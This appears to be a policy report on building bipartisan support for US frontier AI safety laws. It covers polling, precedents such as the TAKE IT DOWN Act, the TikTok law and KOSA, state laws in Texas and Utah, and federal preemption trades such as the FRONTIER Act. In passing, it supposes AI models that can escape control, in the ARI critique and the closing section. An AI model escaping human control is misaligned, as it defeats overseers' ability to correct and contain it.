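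Congress has voted on frontier safety too rarely to show how partisan the issue is. The 99-to-1 vote on state AI laws is a poor measure of opinion, and the House Science Committee's nearly unanimous votes were on bills chosen partly because both parties liked them. State votes and sponsorships suggest more partisanship. Fewer than a third of the AI laws from early 2026 had sponsors from both parties, and only two Republicans voted for SB 1047 in the California Assembly. But these figures may partly reflect one-party control of many legislatures.

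Experiments on other subjects suggest that voters could divide quickly if party leaders did. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen described either a generous or a strict welfare program to students and told some of them which party supported it. Those students mostly followed their party, whatever the program contained. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope similarly found that Republicans became more favorable to a policy when told that Trump supported it, whether the policy was liberal or conservative.

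Party labels don't always have so much power. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the political scientist John Bullock reported that people given a detailed description of a policy responded to its content at least as much as to the parties' positions. Many voters know little about AI policy, though. In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), 31 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI.

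Trump's posts in September were a rough test of his influence on this issue. He called the danger a hoax on September 14, and in polling over the next two days, 73 percent of Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation. That is encouraging for sponsors, but two days is a short time, and the pollsters didn't ask about a bill that Trump opposed. The many Republicans with no opinion of his AI policy might follow him if he attacked a specific bill.

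Arguments that fit an audience's own values may win more support. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer showed in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) that conservatives were more receptive to same-sex marriage when the argument for it appealed to patriotism, and to universal health care when the argument for it appealed to purity. Maloy's remark that the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah" makes the same kind of appeal. But Feinberg and Willer studied ordinary people reading short messages, not legislators under pressure from party leaders to vote no.

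A legislator who breaks with the party can still be attacked over its leader's statements, as happened in the Michigan Senate race. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee and no relation to the Alabama congressman of the same name, called for slowing AI development so that the government could catch up. ABC News reported that his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, still used Trump's statements against him, arguing that Rogers would put Trump's wishes first. If Democrats give Republicans no credit for supporting AI safety, fewer Republicans will have a reason to support it. Their support will matter more from January, when Democrats schedule the votes and Republicans can easily dismiss an AI bill as the other party's. A Republican sponsor who helped write the bill before then will make it harder to dismiss.

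## How cross-party coalitions on technology laws were built

Congress rarely regulates technology companies, but three recent bills to regulate them won large majorities from both parties. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give social media companies a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harms to minors such as eating disorders. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but still hasn't become law.

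| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | TikTok law | Kids Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Senators Ted Cruz (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D); Representatives Maria Elvira Salazar (R) and Madeleine Dean (D) | Representatives Mike Gallagher (R) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) | Senators Marsha Blackburn (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D); Representatives Gus Bilirakis (R) and Kathy Castor (D) |
| Republicans' main reason | Punishing predators | Chinese spying and propaganda | Protecting children from harmful content |
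| Democrats' main reason | Abuse of women and girls | Americans' personal data, Chinese influence | Addictive design by large companies |
| Public pressure | Teenage victims, then Melania Trump | Very little; security officials briefed members in private | Parents whose children had died |
| Left out | Changes to platforms' immunity from lawsuits | General privacy rules | The duty of care, in the version the House passed in 2026 |
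| Opponents | Digital rights groups | TikTok, many of its users, civil liberties groups | Tech trade groups, free speech groups, House Republican leaders |
| Votes | Senate, unanimous consent; House, 409 to 2 | House, 352 to 65 alone and 360 to 58 in a larger bill; Senate, 79 to 18 | Senate, 91 to 3; no House vote in 2024 |
| Procedure | Unanimous consent, then suspension of the rules | Suspension of the rules, then a foreign aid package | Cloture in the Senate |

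The sponsors of all three bills used similar methods. The failures of KOSA and other bills with the same advantages give some idea of which methods mattered.

### A pair of sponsors, and someone who can get a vote

In October 2023, two teenagers, Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, found out that students at their schools had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. According to *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025), Berry's mother asked the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, for help, and his staff drafted the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, joined him as co-lead. She already had a bill on the subject with John Cornyn, also a Texas Republican, and her office says the new bill absorbed it.

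The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously in 2024, but the House never voted on it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. That December, leaders put it into a spending deal, which collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump told Republicans to reject it.

Four months later the House passed essentially the same bill, with only two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, voting no. During those months, Cruz had become chairman of the Commerce Committee, and his staff had recruited supporters and persuaded companies not to oppose the bill. The 19th (2025) reported that Melania Trump had also hosted a roundtable with victims and brought Berry to the president's address to Congress. A Cruz spokesperson told Chow that floor time is usually the hardest thing to get and that the House moved quickly because of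 the first lady.

Powerful sponsors from both parties can't guarantee that a bill gets a vote. In 2024 the chairs of the House and Senate commerce committees, Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed a national privacy law. House Republican leaders disliked it, and McMorris Rodgers canceled the committee's markup minutes before it was due to start.

Cruz and Klobuchar tried again in September 2026, on frontier AI and with Majority Leader Thune as a partner. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites sources who said that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was a large part of the senators' motivation. The three senators had a warning from an insider, a record of working together and control of the Senate schedule, but their talks still stalled. Senators disagreed on whether AI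 testing should be mandatory, whereas nearly everyone had agreed that fake nude images should be removed.

This fits the research on cosponsors, which finds that they help a bill slightly. A Republican sponsor is more useful to an AI bill if they can get a meeting with the leader who controls the calendar.

### Victims as witnesses

The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, has passed the Senate twice, but the House has not acted on it. Its House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, had been a target of such images, and according to Chow, it once seemed to have the best chance of any deepfake bill. Like the Take It Down Act, it addressed a narrow harm that anyone can picture, with victims willing to talk about it, so those advantages can't explain why only the Take It Down Act became law. The first lady's support for that act and Cruz's chairmanship probably explain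 more, though companies also tend to resist bills that create new lawsuits, as the DEFIANCE Act would.

KOSA had even more sympathetic witnesses. Parents carried photographs of their dead children to congressional offices for years, and 91 senators voted for the bill. A House committee approved a version of it in September 2024, but Speaker Johnson worried about free speech and never scheduled a floor vote. He held out even after Musk's company X helped the sponsors rewrite the bill.

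Grieving families are good at getting a problem onto the agenda and making it embarrassing to vote no. They have less power over a leader who can prevent the vote, because he then never has to vote no himself. They can also make compromise harder, because senators who have promised parents a duty of care can't easily go back to them with something weaker.

Advocates of frontier AI rules have few witnesses of this kind, because the catastrophes they want to prevent haven't happened. The closest equivalents are employees who resigned, like Coxon, and people who dealt with an incident, like the staff of Hugging Face. A security engineer who can describe, hour by hour, what OpenAI's models did on her company's servers would probably make a better witness than a professor with an estimate of extinction risk, though no study has compared the two.

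### National security

The TikTok law passed with almost no public campaign for it. Its sponsors relied on the argument that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw, and members of Congress heard the evidence in classified briefings.

The same argument had failed a year earlier with the RESTRICT Act, which Mark Warner and John Thune introduced in March 2023. The bill would have let the Commerce Department block technology from six hostile countries. The White House endorsed it and more than two dozen senators signed on. Then critics on the left and right concluded that it could punish ordinary people for using a banned app through a VPN. Warner disputed this, but the wording was broad enough to make the fear plausible, and the bill never got a committee vote.

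Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote a narrower bill that named TikTok and ByteDance, covered other apps only if they were controlled from one of four countries, and penalized app stores and hosting companies instead of users. TikTok sent its users a message urging them to call Congress, and the calls overwhelmed many offices. The committee voted 50 to 0 to advance the bill the same day. Several members said the calls had shown them the kind of influence they were worried about.

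In the House, 197 Republicans voted for the TikTok bill even though Trump had already come out against it. That should encourage sponsors of AI bills, but Trump was then a candidate and couldn't veto it. As president, he repeatedly postponed enforcing the law, although the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it in January 2025. ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business only in January 2026, a year after the original deadline.

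Concern about China helped export controls on chips, but Johnson uses it as a reason not to regulate American AI developers. In September, the AI working group of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a House group with a chair from each party, asked Trump to seek coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, along with clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. A sponsor could cite this request to argue that the United States can hardly ask China for incident reports that it doesn't collect from its own companies.

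### Different reasons for the same text

Supporters of a bill can have different motives. Some members of Congress wanted TikTok sold because of the data it collected and others because of what it might show teenagers, and a sale satisfied both groups.

That was much harder with KOSA, because its duty of care was so open to interpretation. LGBTQ groups feared that conservative state attorneys general would use it to suppress material about gender identity. In February 2024 the sponsors took enforcement of the duty away from the states, and several large groups dropped their opposition. But some House Republicans feared that a Democratic administration would use the duty against conservative or anti-abortion posts.

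An AI bill that bans "unreasonable" risks could have the same problem. Republicans may expect a future Democratic regulator to call political bias a risk, and Democrats may expect Trump's officials to approve whatever his allies build. A duty to report specific events within 15 days leaves officials much less to interpret, so legislators who distrust each other can more easily agree to it. But a reporting duty also does less than a ban, because reporting an incident doesn't prevent the next one.

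### Leaving out what splits the coalition

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, told Chow that companies accepted it largely because it avoided Section 230, the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what users post. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act's removal rules. Snapchat and Meta endorsed the act.

The bill lost little support among victims by omitting Section 230. Omny Miranda Martone, an advocate and victim of deepfake abuse, told The 19th that victims have different needs but all want the images removed. The act requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

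House negotiators made a similar omission in a children's online safety bill, leaving out a duty of care, but got a different result. Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into the KIDS Act and approved it in March 2026 on a party-line vote. In June, Guthrie reached a deal with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Pallone got privacy protections for minors, a registry of data brokers and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The bill called for platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms. On June 29 the House passed it 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under suspension of the rules.

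The senators behind KOSA cared most about its duty of care. Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5 (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). On October 1, Tammy Rodriguez, a Connecticut mother, was still urging Congress to act (CT Mirror, *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*, 2026). The chambers apparently hadn't agreed on a text by early December, and both bills expire on January 3.

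Each chamber has a children's safety bill with support from both parties, but neither bill can pass the other chamber. Before dropping an issue, a sponsor should find out whether anyone whose consent she needs cares more about it than about the rest of the bill. If an AI bill's House sponsors gave up mandatory testing to win over Republicans, Senate Democrats such as Cantwell might react as Blumenthal did.

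Support from part of the industry has similar limits. Snap and Microsoft endorsed KOSA, but NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, kept fighting it. Cruz's staff, by contrast, had won over Meta, one of the companies best able to block the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Anthropic's support for an AI bill would help less if OpenAI, Meta and Google were all lobbying the Speaker against it.

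### The Pro-Human AI Assembly

On September 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, appeared at a Future of Life Institute event in Washington to demand more human control over AI. In March, the institute had published 33 principles for its "pro-human" movement, including that humans must stay in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Curi (2026) had reported in *Scoop* the day before the event that Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic, was also due to take part.

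Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of the technology companies, but they disagreed about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, starting with chips. The United States probably could not do both, because China would have little reason to sign a treaty with a country that was cutting off its access to AI.

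Other speakers and allies had different goals. Lori Trahan used the event to promote her bill with Jay Obernolte, which she said should "just be the start," Roll Call reported. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

Cross-party alliances often break up over details, but a bill can still pass when they do. In 2013 Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, tried to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Their amendment failed in the House, 205 to 217. Two years later Congress ended the program through the USA FREEDOM Act, which passed the House 338 to 88 and the Senate 67 to 32. Conyers supported it, while Amash voted no because he thought it too weak. By then enough centrists in both parties supported the change to pass it without him.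 The bill also had a deadline that AI bills lack, because the government's legal authority for the program was expiring and Congress had to act.

Coalitions of unlikely allies are better at stopping bills than at writing them. Senators Hawley and Blackburn, Republican governors and Senate Democrats could all oppose the ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 without agreeing on what those laws should contain.

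The assembly did not directly add any votes for an AI bill in the next Senate, because Bannon has no vote and Sanders is already counted among the 56 Democrats. It would help a bill only if Bannon's followers made some Republican senators feel safer about supporting it. Organizers of the next assembly could ask the speakers to endorse a specific clause that requires neither a treaty nor a quarantine, such as mandatory incident reports.

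### The caucuses

On November 19, George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran formally launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group of members who share an interest, and it can't hold a markup, report a bill or schedule a vote. In *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the Office of Rep. George Whitesides calls this one the first in Congress to focus on AI safety and innovation. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable because the White House opposes regulation.

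*Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to propose and endorse bills and, after a serious AI incident, to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members. The briefings may be the most useful part, because in the experiments on state legislators, a caucus staffer's briefings worked better than a lobbyist's. The caucus could also agree in advance on what to ask a company after an incident, so that its members don't spend the first week working out whether the models were being tested at the time.

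The caucus still has only seven Republicans, far fewer than the 30 or so whose votes will be needed from January to pass a bill under suspension of the rules. Votes will be hardest to find in the Senate, where the caucus has no members. House caucuses have to register again in each new Congress, so this one's leaders will have an early chance to recruit. A few more Republicans from the Energy and Commerce Committee would help more than another dozen Democrats.

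The Innovators Caucus, which Suhas Subramanyam and Russell Fry are founding for small AI businesses, could be an ally or a rival. Members who publicly oppose a safety bill before learning that it exempts startups may not reconsider. Staff from the two groups could compare revenue thresholds before either group endorses anything.

### Chatbot bills and catastrophic risk

Child safety is the AI issue that most easily wins votes from both parties. In September 2025, parents whose teenagers had died after long conversations with chatbots testified at a hearing that Hawley chaired. Six weeks later, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The KIDS Act would require parental controls for chatbots, and the four bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August 2026 also address chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation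 Clears Panel*.

Some safety advocates worry that these bills crowd out rules on catastrophic risk. Committees have limited time, and a legislator who has voted to protect children from chatbots can tell voters she has dealt with AI. Some evidence supports this worry. In the first half of 2026, states passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, while only Illinois was close to enacting a law on frontier AI. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its children's bills unanimously but has apparently not marked up Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, which it has had since September 2025.

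On balance, child safety seems to have brought frontier bills more allies than it has cost them. Several children's safety groups supported SB 53. California and New York, the first two states with frontier laws, also enacted rules for companion chatbots in 2025, and Newsom signed California's chatbot law two weeks after he signed SB 53. The states that passed only chatbot laws might otherwise have passed nothing, so their record doesn't show that chatbot bills displaced frontier bills. The federal testing bill also had other obstacles, including a committee chairman with a competing proposal.

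A more serious danger is that opponents could satisfy the children's groups with a separate deal. Cruz's short-lived compromise with Blackburn in 2025, which exempted child-safety laws from his proposed ban on state AI laws, nearly did this. A more clearly worded exemption might have kept her support and left frontier AI laws with fewer defenders. AI safety groups should ask their allies early whether they would oppose a deal that protected only child-safety laws, and be ready to defend those laws in return.

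### Texas and Utah

Republican-controlled legislatures have also passed AI laws, so a Republican member of Congress who wants to regulate AI can point to examples from her own party.

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House, filed a broad bill in December 2024 that resembled Colorado's original law on discrimination by AI. Businesses and conservative groups objected, and in March he filed a much narrower replacement. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

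Among other things, the Texas law forbids building or deploying AI with intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $200,000 for some violations. But because the ban depends on intent, a developer whose model accidentally helps someone make a weapon has probably not broken it. The law also created a program that waives some regulatory requirements for companies testing AI products, which gave businesses a reason to support it.

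Utah started smaller, with a 2024 law that required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in some situations and set up a state office to study the technology. The office looked at mental health first, and in 2025 the legislature passed rules for mental health chatbots that require disclosure and restrict the sale of users' data. Legislators could hear from a state agency that had already studied the subject, much as Newsom could rely on his working group.

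In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who used to work at Google, sponsored a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks and child safety, and would have protected whistleblowers. In February the White House told state senators that it categorically opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died when the session ended in March.

The White House's opposition is the most likely reason Fiefia's bill failed, because the bill had a Republican sponsor, a friendly legislature and a child-safety section. Many bills die in a short session anyway, though. Sponsors in other Republican states should expect similar pressure while Trump is president. They can prepare by finding a governor or legislative leader willing to defend their bills publicly, as Sarah Huckabee Sanders defended state AI laws in 2025.

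### Whether broad support makes a law weak

The KIDS Act and the Texas law both became weaker as they gained supporters. Critics of bipartisan compromise could also cite SB 53, which left out most of SB 1047's requirements, although that change happened within one party.

The TikTok law shows that a bill can win wide support and still be strong. It forced a company with about 170 million American users to give up control of its US business, and it passed the House with more than five sixths of the vote. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is also strong, with prison terms and a 48-hour deadline. Wide support seems to weaken a law mainly when it imposes large costs on companies with many allies in Congress. ByteDance had few, and hardly anyone lobbies for people who publish fake nude images. Frontier developers are large American companies with allies in both parties, so an AI safety bill is likely to lose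 provisions as it gains votes. Its sponsors can limit the loss by deciding beforehand which clauses they will keep even if that means the bill fails.

Broad support can also leave bad wording in a bill, because its sponsors don't need the critics' votes. Chow reports that twelve organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned senators in February 2025 that the TAKE IT DOWN Act could suppress lawful speech. Critics pointed out that people could use takedown requests to remove almost anything they disliked, and the act has no specific penalty for a false request. Trump said he would use the law himself, which alarmed free speech groups. Democrats doubted, according to The 19th, that the FTC could enforce the act after staff cuts and the removal of two commissioners, but nearly all of them voted for it.

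## Trading a federal standard for limits on state law

AI developers and many Republicans want one national rule, while safety advocates and many Democrats want duties that bind developers, such as tests, audits and incident reports. Federal talks on AI keep returning to a trade in which Democrats would get these duties and Republicans would get preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill included no such duties. The 2026 proposals include some, so the debate is now about how much state law to preempt in exchange.

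### Floors, ceilings and expiry dates

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states keep stricter rules, while a federal ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule. Congress can write a ceiling that expires unless a new law renews it, or limit it to certain subjects, such as incident reports, and leave everything else to the states.

Suppose a federal bill would set a standard of strength 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, and three states of equal size have rules at 0, 3 and 8.

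| Design | State at 0 | State at 3 | State at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Ban on state rules with no federal standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Ceiling | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Three-year ceiling, once it expires | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Ceiling on incident reports only | 5 on reports, 0 on the rest | 5 on reports, 3 on the rest | 5 on reports, 8 on the rest |

Residents of the first two states gain as much from a ceiling as from a floor. Only the strict state loses from a ceiling. Companies prefer a ceiling because they would have only one rule to follow. Average strictness rises from 3.7 to 5 under a ceiling and to 6 under a floor, so even a ceiling looks like progress on safety.

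That average can be misleading, because a company that sells one model nationwide may follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. A safety plan published for California protects people in Ohio just as well. If all companies behave this way, the three states already have a strength of 8 in practice. A floor at 5 then adds little, and a ceiling at 5 lowers protection for everyone, including residents of the state with no law. This effect is more likely for duties such as safety plans and tests, which companies can't easily confine to one state. Even then, only the strict state's attorney general can enforce its law.

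If federal preemption has an expiry date, its supporters must pass a new law to keep it past that date, whereas its opponents would otherwise have to pass one to remove it. Temporary preemption can still last a long time. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Supporters of preempting state AI laws often cite that precedent. The Center for American Progress objects that the tax ban covered one well-defined activity, unlike the 2025 proposal on AI.

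### What the White House asked for

In November 2025 Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal group. The executive order he signed on December 11 called for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one put pressure on states in other ways. It directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws. States with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also directed White House advisers to recommend a federal law overriding state AI rules, with exceptions for child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

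In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and not create a new federal body to write AI rules. The president therefore wanted the limits on state law that Republicans would get from the trade, but disliked much of what Democrats would get in return.

The pressure worked in some states but not others. Utah's frontier bill died after the White House opposed it, while Illinois legislators passed theirs almost unanimously. The Illinois bill's sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said of her state, "We're pretty independent" (Fortune, 2026). WLF concludes that preemption will still require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

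### The June draft

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joined by two more members from each party, released such a compromise on June 4, 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. The audit requirement would also lapse after three years, so extending either it or the limit on states would require a new law.

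The draft's main duties applied to a few large developers, but its limit on state law applied to "any" AI model. For example, California requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, confirms that the draft would have overridden that law and lists exempting startups and open-source developers as a benefit. For those developers, the draft would have removed a state duty without replacing it with a federal one.

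The draft's effect on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois was less clear. Lori Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them and listed them separately from the laws it would preempt, but Roll Call pointed out that the bill made no such distinction. DLA Piper thought the clause could override all three. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. The draft spared state laws on what happens "upon or after" a model's deployment, so California's requirement to publish a report with each new model might have survived, but its requirement to write a safety plan probably would not have. Courts would have had to examine each law clause by clause.

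ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that development and deployment can't be cleanly separated, because developers do all the core safety work before release. A state could still have punished the use of a dangerous chatbot, but might not have been able to require its developer to train it differently. This objection is strong because a rule that applies only after release comes too late for a model that can escape or help build a weapon.

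Trahan told critics that states would help enforce the federal law. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' confidential reports and could sue under the law. Her office said this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure." But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle cheaply.

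The draft quickly lost support because of its limits on state law. ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call the draft would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked its focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state lawmakers also objected, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports objections from progressives in Trahan's home state.

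### The narrower bill of July

Seven weeks later the pair announced the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23 with the same three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan showed no further action by early September.

The text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), limits preemption to state requirements for developers on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reports. States keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on government purchases of AI, which Trump's order had also spared. The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals,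 and defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other route, which gives developers some protection against improvised orders.

The changes won over several critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Lori Trahan's office published his comment in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release that includes only praise. In the same release, Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, praised its "coherent federal standard." Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology,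 also endorsed the bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office reproduced by Capitol Releases. All six sponsors stayed, so the narrowing seems to have lost the bill no support in the House.

For frontier safety laws, however, the July limits on states are harsher than June's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the clause, which never expires. Narrowing the limits mainly spared laws on other subjects, such as watermarks and training data. Safety groups that praised the July bill probably liked its stronger federal duties more than its treatment of the states.

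ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the missing expiry date and to the timing. Preemption would begin at once, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days just to write rules for licensing auditors, and ARI expects the market for them to take years to develop. Illinois could lose its audit requirement long before any federal audits began. Both ARI and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. That change would place very little burden on developers, since they would always have a rule to follow, and sponsors seem to have little reason to refuse it.

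Three details in the bill's text deserve as much attention as the timing.

States may not enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that its 2025 law is not new, although the sponsors clearly meant to displace it. Deleting "new," or adding "whether enacted before or after this Act," would settle the question.

The limit on states also covers developers of any size, but the federal duty to write a safety plan applies only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with nothing yet to sell would escape the federal duty, and no state could impose its own. The sponsors could close this gap by preempting state duties only for developers that have the matching federal duty.

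According to Lori Trahan's office, the bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. So only Congress could extend the law to capable models trained with less computing power.

### Trahan's revision in November

After the election, Trahan rewrote the bill to set a federal minimum instead of a maximum, so states could keep stricter rules. Obernolte had not signed on by early December.

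| | June draft | July bill (H.R. 9925) | Trahan's November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | None that are stricter than the federal rule |
| Expiry of the limit on states | Three years | None | Does not arise |
| Support gained | Members of both parties for a comprehensive draft | Several safety and consumer groups | An answer to the main objection of groups such as ARI |
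| Support lost | Safety groups, labor, state lawmakers, many Democrats | No sponsor | Obernolte, at least for now |

Obernolte hasn't needed to explain himself, but a floor can't guarantee what he promised. In July, Jay Obernolte's office presented the bill as "a uniform national standard" that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations," and he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road." Trahan loses a Republican who knows the subject well and has worked on it with his party's leaders, but gains a text that more Democrats can accept. That may be sensible in the House, where Democrats will have a majority from January. In the Senate, they will hold 56 seats, so the bill would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate.

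The two sides might agree on a federal law that caps the paperwork states can require and sets a minimum standard for safety. The law could set one incident form, one deadline and one place to file, while leaving states free to require stronger tests or audits. This would spare developers the duplicate work that is hardest to justify, and states could still respond to new dangers.

### The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks

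The Senate's negotiators never published a text, so the terms are known only from reporters' sources. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks, with input from Maria Cantwell. According to Stan, Cruz had scheduled a committee markup before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

The warnings from AI company employees revived the effort. On September 10, Gold reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, though Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to action that year.

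*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes the terms under discussion. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

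The trade looked fairly balanced, but the senators could not agree on who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models," and Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test them. Thune's version let companies opt in. Cruz described the bill's purpose more narrowly than either Democrat did. He said it addressed biological or nuclear threats, while Cantwell also wanted tests for cyberattacks.

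The dispute over testing affected the rest of the bill. A power to block unsafe models does little if officials learn about a model only from the company that wants to release it. A court would also struggle to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care if the developer held all the evidence. Cantwell had reason to resist giving up state laws for a federal standard with voluntary tests. In the example above, voluntary tests might lower the federal standard from 5 to 2, and a ceiling at that level would weaken the rules in the state at 3 as well as the state at 8.

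By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that without a bipartisan agreement, "any markup would have to be during a lame duck." Apparently, by early December the senators had introduced no bill and Cruz's committee had held no such markup.

Even if the Senate talks had succeeded, a law would have been unlikely that fall because the House was due to meet for only one more week before the election. The talks may still matter because two Republican leaders were willing to discuss a duty of care and a power to block models. A sponsor looking for Republican votes in 2027 could start from those terms.

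### Is there really a patchwork?

The best argument for preemption is that frontier AI is a national matter. Companies train a model once and sell it everywhere, so a strict law in California governs people in Texas who never voted for it. States also lack classified information about weapons and the laboratories to test models for weapons risks, and no state can order a model shut down nationwide. A single regulator would know whom to call in an emergency, and a company dealing with an escaped model would not have to file several reports under different deadlines.

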